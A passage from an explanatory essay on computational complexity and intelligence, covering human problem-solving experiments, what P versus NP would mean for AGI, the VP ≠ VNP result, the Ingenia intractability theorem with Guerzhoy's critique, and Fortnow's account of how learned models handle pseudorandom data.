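Near the transition, people also spent about 5 seconds longer on tour problems and 16 seconds longer on SAT formulas. In the knapsack experiment, everyone had to use the full 25 seconds.

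Distance from the transition predicts only the average difficulty of random problems. For individual problems, Franco and colleagues measured the gap between the limit in the question and the best achievable result. If the shortest tour is 100 km, for example, it is harder to decide whether a tour of 101 km or less exists than whether one of 150 km or less does. For tours, the measure is

| length limit − length of the shortest tour | ÷ √(area of the map × number of cities)

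This gap explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between tour problems, 47% between knapsack problems and 17% between SAT formulas.

Franco and colleagues conclude that hardness comes partly from the problem itself, whatever algorithm or device solves it. The gap affected people's performance even when the right answer was "no". If people had tried possibilities at random, all problems without a solution should have been about equally hard, so the researchers infer that people rule out whole groups of possibilities at once.

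A simpler explanation is that people often estimate. Someone who judges by eye that the shortest tour is about 100 km, give or take 5 km, will make most of their mistakes when the limit is close to 100 km. They will probably also take longer to answer those questions, even without much searching.

People's errors support this explanation for tours and knapsacks. On these problems, they were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "yes" or "no". If they had answered "yes" only after finding a solution, they would never have been wrong when none existed, so they must sometimes have answered "yes" without finding one. With SAT formulas, they did worse when the right answer was "yes", as one would expect if they looked for a solution and answered "no" when they failed to find one.

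The experiments cannot show how effort grows with size, because all the problems of each type had the same number of cities, variables or items. Some were also tiny, with only five variables (32 possible settings) or six items (64 possible sets).

### Brain activity

Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, scanned the brains of 20 people while each worked on 56 knapsack questions. The participants answered 78% correctly, and the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high near the phase transition as elsewhere.

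People had 22 seconds to work on each question after seeing the limits. In the first quarter of that time, the scans showed no significant difference between problems near the transition and problems away from it. In the second quarter, several frontal and parietal regions were less active for the harder problems. By the last quarter, other regions were more active for the harder problems, including the anterior insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the intraparietal sulcus.

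These three regions respond to many kinds of demanding task. Their activity is consistent with people working harder on difficult problems, but it does not show which algorithm people use. Greater activity could come from a longer search, more careful estimation or uncertainty about the answer.

### An experiment that could separate the two answers

People should fail on hard problems whether they use a fast method that works on a limited range of problems or a long search that may run out of time. Existing experiments can't easily distinguish these cases, because they either set short time limits or gave people little reason to keep looking for the exact answer. Murawski and Bossaerts found that people who spent longer on a knapsack problem chose more valuable sets of items but were no more likely to find the best set. This fits a fixed method better than a systematic search, but the experiment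 paid people according to the value of their set, not for finding the best one.

A better test would keep problem size fixed and vary only structure. Researchers could give people 12-item knapsack problems with Sahni-k values from 0 to 3, set no time limit, and pay only for the best set. Someone who searched systematically, first packing no items by trial, then one, then two, then three, would need at most 1, 13, 79 and 299 tries for Sahni-k values of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their solution times should rise steeply with Sahni-k while their accuracy stays high. Someone who relied on the greedy rule and a few swaps should take about the same time on every problem and make more mistakes as Sahni-k rises.

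Many people would probably take somewhat longer and make more mistakes, possibly because they had started a search and abandoned it. The researchers could then raise the payment and let people write down the sets they had tried. If accuracy recovered and times rose in line with the number of tries, people would be searching. If people still answered quickly and wrongly, they would be using a method that works only on easier problems.

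A similar test with tours would keep the number of dots constant but arrange them so that the shortest tour enters the same visible cluster several times. People who always complete one cluster before moving on would draw these tours at their usual speed but make them longer than necessary. People who can search beyond the clusters would slow down and sometimes find the shortest tour.

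## What would an answer to P versus NP mean for general intelligence?

The experiments provide no evidence that people can solve NP-hard problems in general. The answer to P versus NP might still affect whether anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. A fast enough algorithm for NP-complete problems would make AGI much easier to build. A proof that P ≠ NP would barely change the prospects for AGI, although some people argue that it would rule AGI out.

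### If P = NP and the algorithm is fast

Suppose someone found an algorithm that solved SAT in about n² steps. Learning from examples would become a routine calculation. The method in *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* is to find the smallest circuit that fits the data. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and the data are inputs with their correct outputs, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "not a cat". The search would have three steps:

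1. Ask whether any circuit with at most s gates gives the correct output for every example. This is an NP question, because one can check a proposed circuit by running it on the examples.
2. Vary s to find the smallest number of gates for which the answer is yes.
3. Work out the circuit one bit at a time. Ask whether some circuit of that size fits the data and has a description starting with 0. If so, keep the 0, and otherwise write a 1. Then do the same for the next bit.

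A circuit of 1,000 gates takes about 25,000 bits to describe, with 25 bits per gate to record its type and where its inputs come from. There are up to 2^25,000 such circuits, but the third step needs only 25,000 questions.

The circuit would probably work on new examples too. A circuit that is wrong on more than 1% of cases fits m random examples with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. The chance that any of the 2^25,000 circuits is this bad and still fits all the examples is therefore at most 2^25,000 × 0.99ᵐ. With 1.75 million examples, that is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. Smaller circuits have shorter descriptions, so they need fewer examples for the same guarantee.

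P = NP would make this search efficient but would not remove the need for data. Aaronson estimates that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If imitating a person took a circuit with a description of 10¹⁴ bits, the same guarantee would require about 7 × 10¹⁵ examples, or one a second for 220 million years. A far smaller circuit may be enough, and people clearly learn from fewer examples. But someone would still have to collect the examples or write a program that could distinguish good answers from bad ones. A program can easily measure the length of a route, but it is hard to write one that judges whether a decision is wise.

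P = NP alone would not make every task easy. To play perfect chess on boards of any size, a program must find a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on to the end of the game. Problems with this many alternations are PSPACE-hard, like Bylander's planning problem. Fortnow suggests searching instead for an efficient program that beats every slightly smaller one, if such a program exists. Machine learning has already produced superhuman players without relying on P = NP or such a search. DeepMind's AlphaZero, developed in 2017, learned chess and Go from only the rules.

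### Gödel's letter

Mathematics would change most, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. The logician Kurt Gödel described this in a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, fifteen years before Cook's theorem.

Gödel asked how long a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string of n symbols takes exponential time. Gödel wrote that if a machine needed only about Kn or Kn² steps, for some constant K, this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude". Mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions to machines and would only have to choose the axioms. They could set n so high that, if the machine found no proof, more thought about the question would be pointless.

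Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof within a given length is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for SAT would solve this problem too. Aaronson expected that such an algorithm could probably settle the other six Millennium Prize Problems. It could fail only on statements whose shortest formal proofs are too long to write down.

AI has since achieved part of this without P = NP. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity in November 2026 that four years earlier he had not imagined AI models finding proofs by themselves so soon. By then an AI system had produced a formal proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six. But when OpenAI ran a system on roughly 4,000 open problems, full or partial results were reported for only 372 groups of them. Someone with Gödel's machine would expect an answer to every problem with a proof or disproof of manageable length.

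### If P = NP but the algorithm is slow

An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of size 10. The consequences Gödel described depended on a running time close to n or n², and a proof of P = NP might not provide an algorithm that fast.

If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding satisfying assignments has been available since 1973. Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of its length, and checks every output. If the fastest program for SAT is k bits long, Levin's program takes about 2ᵏ times as long to find a satisfying assignment. Its running time is still polynomial because k is fixed, but if k is 1,000, it is about 10³⁰¹ times slower.

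A slow algorithm could still contain ideas that lead to a faster one. Until someone found it, engineers would keep using today's solvers and learning methods.

### If P ≠ NP

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem. That doesn't settle how long the hardest instances take. An algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps is slower than polynomial, but on an input of size 1,000 it takes about 9 billion steps, or nine seconds at a billion steps a second. P ≠ NP also doesn't settle which instances are hard or how often they arise.

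On 3 December 2026 Fortnow made the same point on the Computational Complexity blog. He wrote that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, today's SAT solvers and neural networks might still handle the problems people care about. Most researchers already assume that P ≠ NP, so proving it would mainly remove that assumption from their theorems.

### The proof of VP ≠ VNP

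The nearest result so far is the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, where a 1 in the table means that a person can do a job.

| | Cooking | Driving | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each way of choosing one number from every row, without using any column twice, gives a product of the chosen numbers. The permanent is the sum of these products. Here it is 3, because there are three ways to give each person a different job that they can do. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them according to a fixed rule, which gives −1.

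The subtraction makes the determinant much easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, because the extra products cancel. A program can therefore turn the numbers below the diagonal into zeros and multiply the numbers on the diagonal. This shortcut fails for the permanent because the extra products don't cancel.

| Rows in the table | Products to add up | Steps for the determinant, about n³ | Steps for the permanent by the best known methods, about 2ⁿ |
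|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 27,000 | 1 billion |
| 100 | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1 million | 10³⁰ |

VP contains the formulas, such as the determinant, that take only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to compute. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such formulas. The permanent is among the hardest formulas in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP means that computing it takes more than a polynomial number of these operations.

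On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's model and then OpenAI's proved lower bounds on the number of operations needed to compute the permanent of a table with n rows. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bound is 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both hold in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

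These bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they grow slowly. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n³ for a table with 134 million rows and reaches n¹⁰ only at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The best known methods take about 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps needed could lie anywhere in a wide range.

### Why P versus NP does not follow

P versus NP is about finding one solution, while VP versus VNP is about adding up all of them. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between the power of "there exists" and the power of a sum. In the job table, a program can find one valid set of jobs in polynomial time, but counting all the valid sets is at least as hard as any NP problem. Even a proof that ordinary computers cannot count solutions quickly would therefore leave P versus NP open.

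VP ≠ VNP does not prove that much either, because it covers only methods that add and multiply. An ordinary program can also read a number's digits and choose its next step based on them. For example, it can tell from the last digit whether a whole number is odd, which no fixed formula of additions and multiplications can do for all whole numbers. Such a program might compute the permanents of tables of 0s and 1s quickly without contradicting the new theorem.

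In a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives another sign that algebraic methods may be much weaker. Deciding whether a simple logical formula is ever true is NP-complete. A program can answer the corresponding algebraic question, whether a formula of additions and multiplications is ever nonzero, by trying random numbers. A formula that isn't always zero is zero at very few points, so a few random tries will almost certainly give a nonzero value.

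### Where P versus NP stood in December 2026

Nobody has published a proof either way, and Fortnow sees no workable approach. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he illustrates the difficulty with a made-up algorithm for detecting large groups of mutual friends in a network. The algorithm, which doesn't actually work, never searches for a group. It calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the whole network and answers "yes" if two of them in prime-numbered positions are far enough apart. A proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every fast algorithm, including ones as strange as this.

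Alan Turing ruled out infinitely many programs with one short argument when he proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. His argument relativizes, which means it would still hold if all programs shared an outside source of answers. Some such sources make P equal to NP and others make them different, so no relativizing argument can settle the question. Aaronson describes another barrier, called natural proofs. Many combinatorial arguments, if they worked, would yield fast ways to tell random functions from the imitations that cryptographers use.

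AI systems are trying to settle P versus NP. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public website where 117 AI agents had proved 457 small results about twenty hours after it opened in November. Maier sees no evidence that these results bring an answer closer.

Fortnow may be wrong that he will never see a proof, because his forecasts about AI have been too cautious before. In June he pointed to a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium Problems, but by the end of November AI had helped settle two of the Millennium Problems. Aaronson would not guess whether a proof of P ≠ NP would take a day or more than a year. His confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%.

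*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on 28 November that people were speculating about unpublished results, and warned that a solution to P versus NP would put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk. The warning applies only to a fast algorithm showing that P = NP, since a proof that P ≠ NP would not help anyone break a code.

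### From P ≠ NP to "no AGI"

The argument that P ≠ NP makes AGI impossible has two premises:

1. No machine can solve NP-hard problems efficiently in general.
2. Human-level intelligence requires solving NP-hard problems efficiently in general.

If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can efficiently solve NP-complete problems in general. Human-level intelligence doesn't require this ability, because people don't have it either. In Murawski and Bossaerts's experiment, people usually failed to find the most valuable set of items that would fit in a knapsack, even when there were a dozen items or fewer. Aaronson adds that anyone who could solve NP-complete problems could also factor enormous numbers, which people do worse than computers. He doubts that unaided people can efficiently solve even every problem in P, such as testing whether a large number is prime.

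If the second premise required solving only the instances of NP-hard problems that people do handle, P ≠ NP would no longer support the conclusion, because it doesn't imply that those instances are hard for a machine.

### From human skill to P = NP

People's skill at the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, does not show that P = NP, even if the brain is an ordinary computer. People drew good tours within a minute or two, but this is compatible with P ≠ NP because the maps were random and the tours of large maps were usually not the shortest.

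If people could quickly find the shortest tour of every possible map, Aaronson would take this as evidence that ordinary computers cannot simulate people efficiently. It would not be proof, because the explanation could instead be that P equals NP.

He also considers a weaker possibility, that people are better than any efficient program at special cases with "higher-level structure". His examples in 2011 were seeing why eleven pigeons don't fit in ten holes, proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. People have since lost some of that advantage. Solvers that detect symmetry can handle the pigeon problem, and in October 2026 OpenAI's system reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices from about n^2.371 to n^2.25, after people had made only tiny improvements for decades.

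### The lookup table

Other arguments against AGI claim that some human abilities are beyond any computer, however long it runs. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They held that mathematicians can see that their own rules of reasoning are consistent, while a machine following fixed rules cannot prove this about its own rules.

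Aaronson replies with a thought experiment about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to tell which it is. People accept each other as human after exchanging a finite amount of information, for which he generously allows 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could list every possible conversation up to that length, along with what a particular person would say next in each. A program that looked up its replies in this table would converse exactly like that person. Because the table is finite, the program exists in the mathematical sense, and no theorem about what computers can never compute rules it out.

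Nobody could build the table, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible conversations of even 100 letters and spaces, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An opponent of AI could therefore claim that every program that passes the test needs time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If that were true, AGI would be impossible in practice. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for the claim, and notes that proving it is out of reach when nobody can even prove P ≠ NP.

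Chatbots are now evidence against the idea that humanlike conversation requires exponential computation. The computation a standard language model does grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert judges would be harder to pass, but nothing suggests that the computation needed would become exponential.

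The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a different possibility to Aaronson, that an efficient program exists but takes exponential resources to find. A forum essay, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, argues that this is quite likely. The essay attributes evolution's success in finding human intelligence to luck, since only planets where evolution succeeded have observers who can ask how it happened.

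That reply weakens the evidence from evolution, but it doesn't show that the search is hard. P ≠ NP doesn't show this either. Building AGI requires finding only one suitable program, and a general search problem can be NP-hard while a particular case is easy. Engineers also have help that evolution lacked, including working brains to study and an enormous record of what people have written and done.

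## Is learning a human-level mind provably intractable?

Finding a mind can be a much harder computational problem than running one. The tractable cognition thesis is about running a mind, which is how a brain gets from a situation to a response. Finding a mind means arriving at a brain or program that responds well, whether through evolution, a child's learning or engineering. Ciphers show how large the difference can be. A computer that has the key to a 128-bit cipher can decrypt a short message in microseconds, but a computer that has to find the key may need to try about 10³⁸ of them.

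Training a neural network means adjusting its numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. Theorists have known since the late 1980s that training can be NP-hard even when the trained network takes almost no time to run.

### Training three nodes

A threshold unit is a simplified neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

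A single threshold unit cannot detect that exactly one of two inputs is on. It must output 0 when both are off, so its threshold must be above zero. It must output 1 when either input is on alone, so each weight must reach the threshold by itself. But then the two weights together also reach it, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Three units can compute this correctly. One detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the third outputs 1 when the first is active and the second is not.

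Linear programming can find weights that make a single threshold unit fit a set of labelled examples, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete for a network of just three threshold units, two of which feed into the third. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) stress that this is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that the training problems engineers meet are hard.

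The theorem also fixes the size of the network in advance, and a larger network can make fitting the examples trivial. If the inputs are strings of bits, a program can create one unit for each example labelled 1, make it respond only to that example, and have a final unit output 1 whenever any of the others does. This network matches every example without any search, but it has only memorised them and outputs 0 for every new input.

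A more useful hardness result would therefore concern predictions about new inputs, and would apply to learned programs of any form.

### Functions that no fast learner can find

Leslie Valiant defined this kind of learning in 1984. A learner sees random examples of a function and must, with high probability, produce a program that is wrong on only a small share of new examples. Kearns and Valiant later showed that a method that could learn every small circuit in this sense would break cryptography. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) cites this result as background.

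Public-key encryption shows how a function could be fast to compute but hard to learn from examples. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt it. An attacker could encrypt a million random messages and label each encrypted version with the first bit of the original. These are correctly labeled training examples for the function "first bit of the decrypted message", which the owner of the private key can compute quickly. A learner that could predict this bit for new encrypted messages would let the attacker read the first bit of other people's messages. If the encryption really hides that bit, no fast learner can predict it.

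The obstacle is computation, not a shortage of data. Suppose the learner knows that a 128-bit key determines the function. Each example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 200 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. But the learner still has no fast way to find that key.

If secure codes exist, some functions are therefore easy to compute but infeasible to learn. This does not settle whether human behaviour is one of them.

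### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that human-level cognition cannot feasibly be learned. To show this, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution D of human behavior in different situations. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any existing or future learning method.

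Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A no longer than a limit K. With probability at least δ(n), the program must satisfy

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits used to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| / |B| is how often a behaviour chosen at random would succeed. The quantities δ(n) and ε(n) can be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

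This requirement is very weak. Suppose situations are 100 bits long, and 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If ε(n) is 1/n³, Ingenia's program has to succeed only 1.0001% of the time, and her method has to produce such a program only occasionally.

The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, even if every program under consideration runs in polynomial time. It is therefore compatible with the tractable cognition thesis, because a mind could run efficiently and still be infeasible to find.

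### How the proof works

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a way to draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- Some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss.

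The problem is to decide which of the two cases holds. Van Rooij and colleagues derive its intractability from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara, even though the cases are so different that telling them apart looks easy. A fast method would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP.

van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

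1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times on samples of (x, y).
3. Test every program it produces on new samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the first case, a perfect program exists, so the method must sometimes find one that beats a coin toss. If it succeeds in one run out of 1,000, 10,000 runs will almost certainly include a success. If the successful program is right 50.1% of the time, about 30 million new samples are enough to distinguish it reliably from luck. In the second case, no program beats a coin toss, so every program fails this test. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist only if Perfect-vs-Chance is easy too.

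This proof depends on the size limit. In the "chance" case, a program somewhat longer than k might still predict every answer, so a learner allowed to use longer programs could beat a coin toss in both cases, and the test would no longer separate them. Engineers may therefore be able to avoid the difficulty by allowing longer programs, just as they may avoid Blum and Rivest's by using a network with more than three nodes. The result about public-key codes has no such limit, but it assumes that secure codes exist.

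### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a coherent part of one, such as language. They therefore call today's systems "decoys", which must behave unlike people in exponentially many situations. When a system looks human-like, they infer that nobody has tested it hard enough.

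The theorem also rules out quickly building a mind piece by piece, because quickly learning each capacity and quickly joining the results would be a fast method for the whole.

Van Rooij and colleagues still accept that cognition is a form of computation. They want psychologists to use computational ideas to develop theories instead of treating engineered systems as models of people. They also use the theorem to dispute companies' claims that AGI is inevitable, because in their view nobody can promise that a search will succeed without a feasible way of carrying it out.

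### One letter, two meanings

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap between the theorem and these conclusions. The letter D has two meanings in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from.

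The first step of the reduction depends on the switch. That step gives the learning method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which encode an NP-hard problem and have no known connection with anything people do. A method that learns from human behaviour need not work on such samples. If it fails on them, the reduction fails and no contradiction follows.

The proof works if AI-by-Learning instead means learning from every samplable distribution. But the name is then misleading, because the problem has become learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Theorists have known since the 1980s that this is probably infeasible.

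Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Only the names of the proof's variables refer to people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of ImageNet photographs" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The argument would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy.

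Nobody has shown that Ingenia's task is easier overall than the real one, so the theorem doesn't establish a lower bound on the real task's difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues present it as a lower bound because Ingenia has perfect data and only has to meet a low standard. Those assumptions do make her task easier, but requiring her method to work on every samplable distribution makes it harder. The error resembles calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, without checking whether every clause has only two variables, which would make the formula easy to solve.

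This objection defeats the claim that AGI has been proved infeasible. The theorem limits methods that must learn from every distribution, but human behaviour is one distribution with a lot of structure. For example, chess players almost always make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar.

### Has anyone cleared the bar?

The theorem's low standard also lets us check whether human behaviour looks like one of the hard distributions. If it did, learned programs would do no better than chance at behaving like people once situations were long enough.

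A random string of letters and spaces is almost never a reply a person would send, so the success rate of random guessing is practically zero. For messages of 1,000 bits (a sentence or two) and ε(n) = 1/n², a chatbot passes if it gives a plausible human reply to slightly more than one message in a million. Chatbots give plausible replies most of the time. In the experiment by Jones and Bergen, judges even picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

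Van Rooij and colleagues expect learned systems to fail this standard, and they could reply that the failure appears only in longer or more complex situations. A theorem about what happens as n grows cannot rule that out, but it also gives no reason to expect failure at the sizes people deal with. Systems can still differ from people in many ways that careful tests reveal, but the evidence for those differences does not depend on the theorem.

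### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy argues that to prove intractability, someone would first have to define "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and then show that a known hard problem can be translated into that behaviour. Showing that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be enough, but he knows of no argument that it is.

A simpler argument for intractability might start from the fact that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper. Some human behaviour therefore consists of carrying out ciphers and other functions that nobody can learn from inputs and outputs alone. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and that the task becomes unnatural if they don't. Neither a learner nor a human observer can predict a message encrypted with a secret key. A human-like system only needs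 to apply the cipher correctly when given the rules and the key.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some patterns before it sees any data. No learner does well on all possible problems, but one whose assumptions suit a particular problem can do very well on it. Convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet, assume that a feature such as an edge looks the same wherever it appears in a picture, so they can scan a whole image for it with the same nine weights. Without this assumption, a layer that connected every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every one of an equal number of units would need about 2.5 billion weights.

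Guerzhoy claims that no one has proved that engineers can't find a suitable inductive bias for AGI. He accepts that they might never find one, and he leaves open whether someone could repair the proof. He does not claim that AGI is possible through machine learning, let alone inevitable.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer. The nearest thing to one is van Rooij's point on social media that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since fast programs can also generate gibberish and the outputs of ciphers. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the theorem's conclusion in a 2026 article on the use of AI in psychology, which Radboud University announced in *De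 sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*.

### How learned models cope with complexity

The world is full of processes that nobody can reverse, but Fortnow argues that machine learning succeeds by treating what it cannot work out as chance. This would explain why functions that are infeasible to learn, if there are any, don't cause trouble for learning systems all the time.

His account depends on the difference between sampling from a distribution and computing it. Sampling only means generating strings with the right probabilities. A distribution is computable if a fast program can calculate, for any string x, the total probability of all strings up to x in numerical order. This is equivalent to calculating the probability of each next bit given the bits so far. A language model does essentially the same thing, but with word fragments called tokens instead of bits.

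If one-way functions exist, calculating the probabilities in a distribution can be harder than sampling from it. For a one-way function f, a program can easily choose a random x and print f(x) followed by x. But if it could also efficiently calculate the probability of each next bit after f(x), it could find an input that produces f(x) one bit at a time. That would invert f, which is hard by definition.

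Fortnow models a trained network as a P/poly-computable distribution. P/poly is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a polynomial-size table of advice that is fixed for each input size, and in this model the advice is the network's weights. Leading models have about a trillion weights and accept inputs of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the input length. Training takes months, while the trained network answers in seconds or minutes. P/poly places no limit on the time needed to find the advice, so Fortnow's model describes what a trained network can do but not how hard it was to train.

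He adds the condition that the model gives every string of n bits a probability of at least 2^(−nᵏ) for some fixed k. Standard networks meet it because their final step never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

### Learning from a fake coin

Fortnow's main theorem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string which no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. Let D be the distribution of its outputs, U the distribution of real coin tosses and μ a learned model. The usual measure of how badly μ fits D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

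KL(D‖μ) = average, over strings x drawn from D, of log₂(D(x) / μ(x))

This is the average number of bits wasted by storing a string from D with a code designed for μ. If a generator turns 128-bit seeds into 1,000-bit strings, the coin-toss model wastes 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits per string, so a much better model exists in principle.

The theorem is that no P/poly-computable model can achieve a useful part of that improvement. If such a model μ fits D at least as well as U does, then for every fixed c, KL(U‖μ) is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough, so μ must be almost exactly the coin-toss model.

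The proof gives each string x a score, log₂(1/μ(x)) − n, which is the number of extra bits that μ needs for x compared with the coin-toss model:

1. Since μ fits the generator at least as well as U does, the average score on the generator's strings is zero or less.
2. A fast program can calculate the score. If its average on real coin tosses were noticeably different, the score would reveal which strings came from the generator. The two averages must therefore be almost equal.
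3. The average score on real coin tosses is KL(U‖μ), which is never negative. It must therefore be almost zero.

A model trained on such data learns to predict it as if it were a series of coin tosses, which is the best prediction available to it, and does so without finding the hidden seed. The same applies to the unpredictable parts of human behaviour. Someone who reads an email up to the words "your temporary password is" cannot guess the password but knows what sort of thing comes next, so a human-like program needs only to produce a plausible password.

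This helps explain why hard-to-learn functions cause so few problems in practice, but it doesn't explain how training finds good weights for everything else. Fortnow acknowledges this gap with an example using the cipher AES. Suppose the data consist of blocks encrypted with the same secret key, each followed by its original. A network with the key stored in its weights would predict the originals perfectly, so an excellent model exists within P/poly. But a training method that could find it would break the cipher. Training does find good weights for language and images, and complexity theory has no general explanation of why.

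### Children as an existence proof

The existence of people shows that a search for a human-level mind can succeed. Human minds result from two searches, the evolution of the human genome and each child's learning from experience.

The second search, a child's learning, is reliable. Billions of children have learned to speak, reason and get along with others within about two decades, from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Human behaviour is therefore feasible to learn for at least one kind of learner, a human brain with the inductive bias its genes provide. That bias also has a fairly short description. The human genome's roughly three billion letters take up about 750 megabytes, although a living cell is needed to interpret them.

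Any argument that finding a human-level mind is intractable must therefore show that finding the bias is intractable. Evolution produced this bias without foresight, but perhaps only by extraordinary luck.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) turns this possibility into a dilemma for sceptics. Suppose that the mind is physical and that no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language unless P = NP. Then, since such creatures exist, either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Guerzhoy considers it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to accept such an event.

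Nobody has proved that evolution's search was intractable, so it is more natural to reject that assumption than to appeal to P = NP. Even if P = NP, and a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems therefore exists, there is no sign that mutation and selection run one.

### Was evolution lucky?

The forum essay that attributes human intelligence to luck treats AGI design as a search for a program that scores highly on a mathematical measure of intelligence. It conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the program's length, based on loose parallels with NP-complete problems. If the conjecture were true, evolution would almost always fail to produce human-level intelligence, and humans would be one of its rare successes. Engineers would then have to copy the part evolution found by luck from the brain, because they could not find it again by searching.

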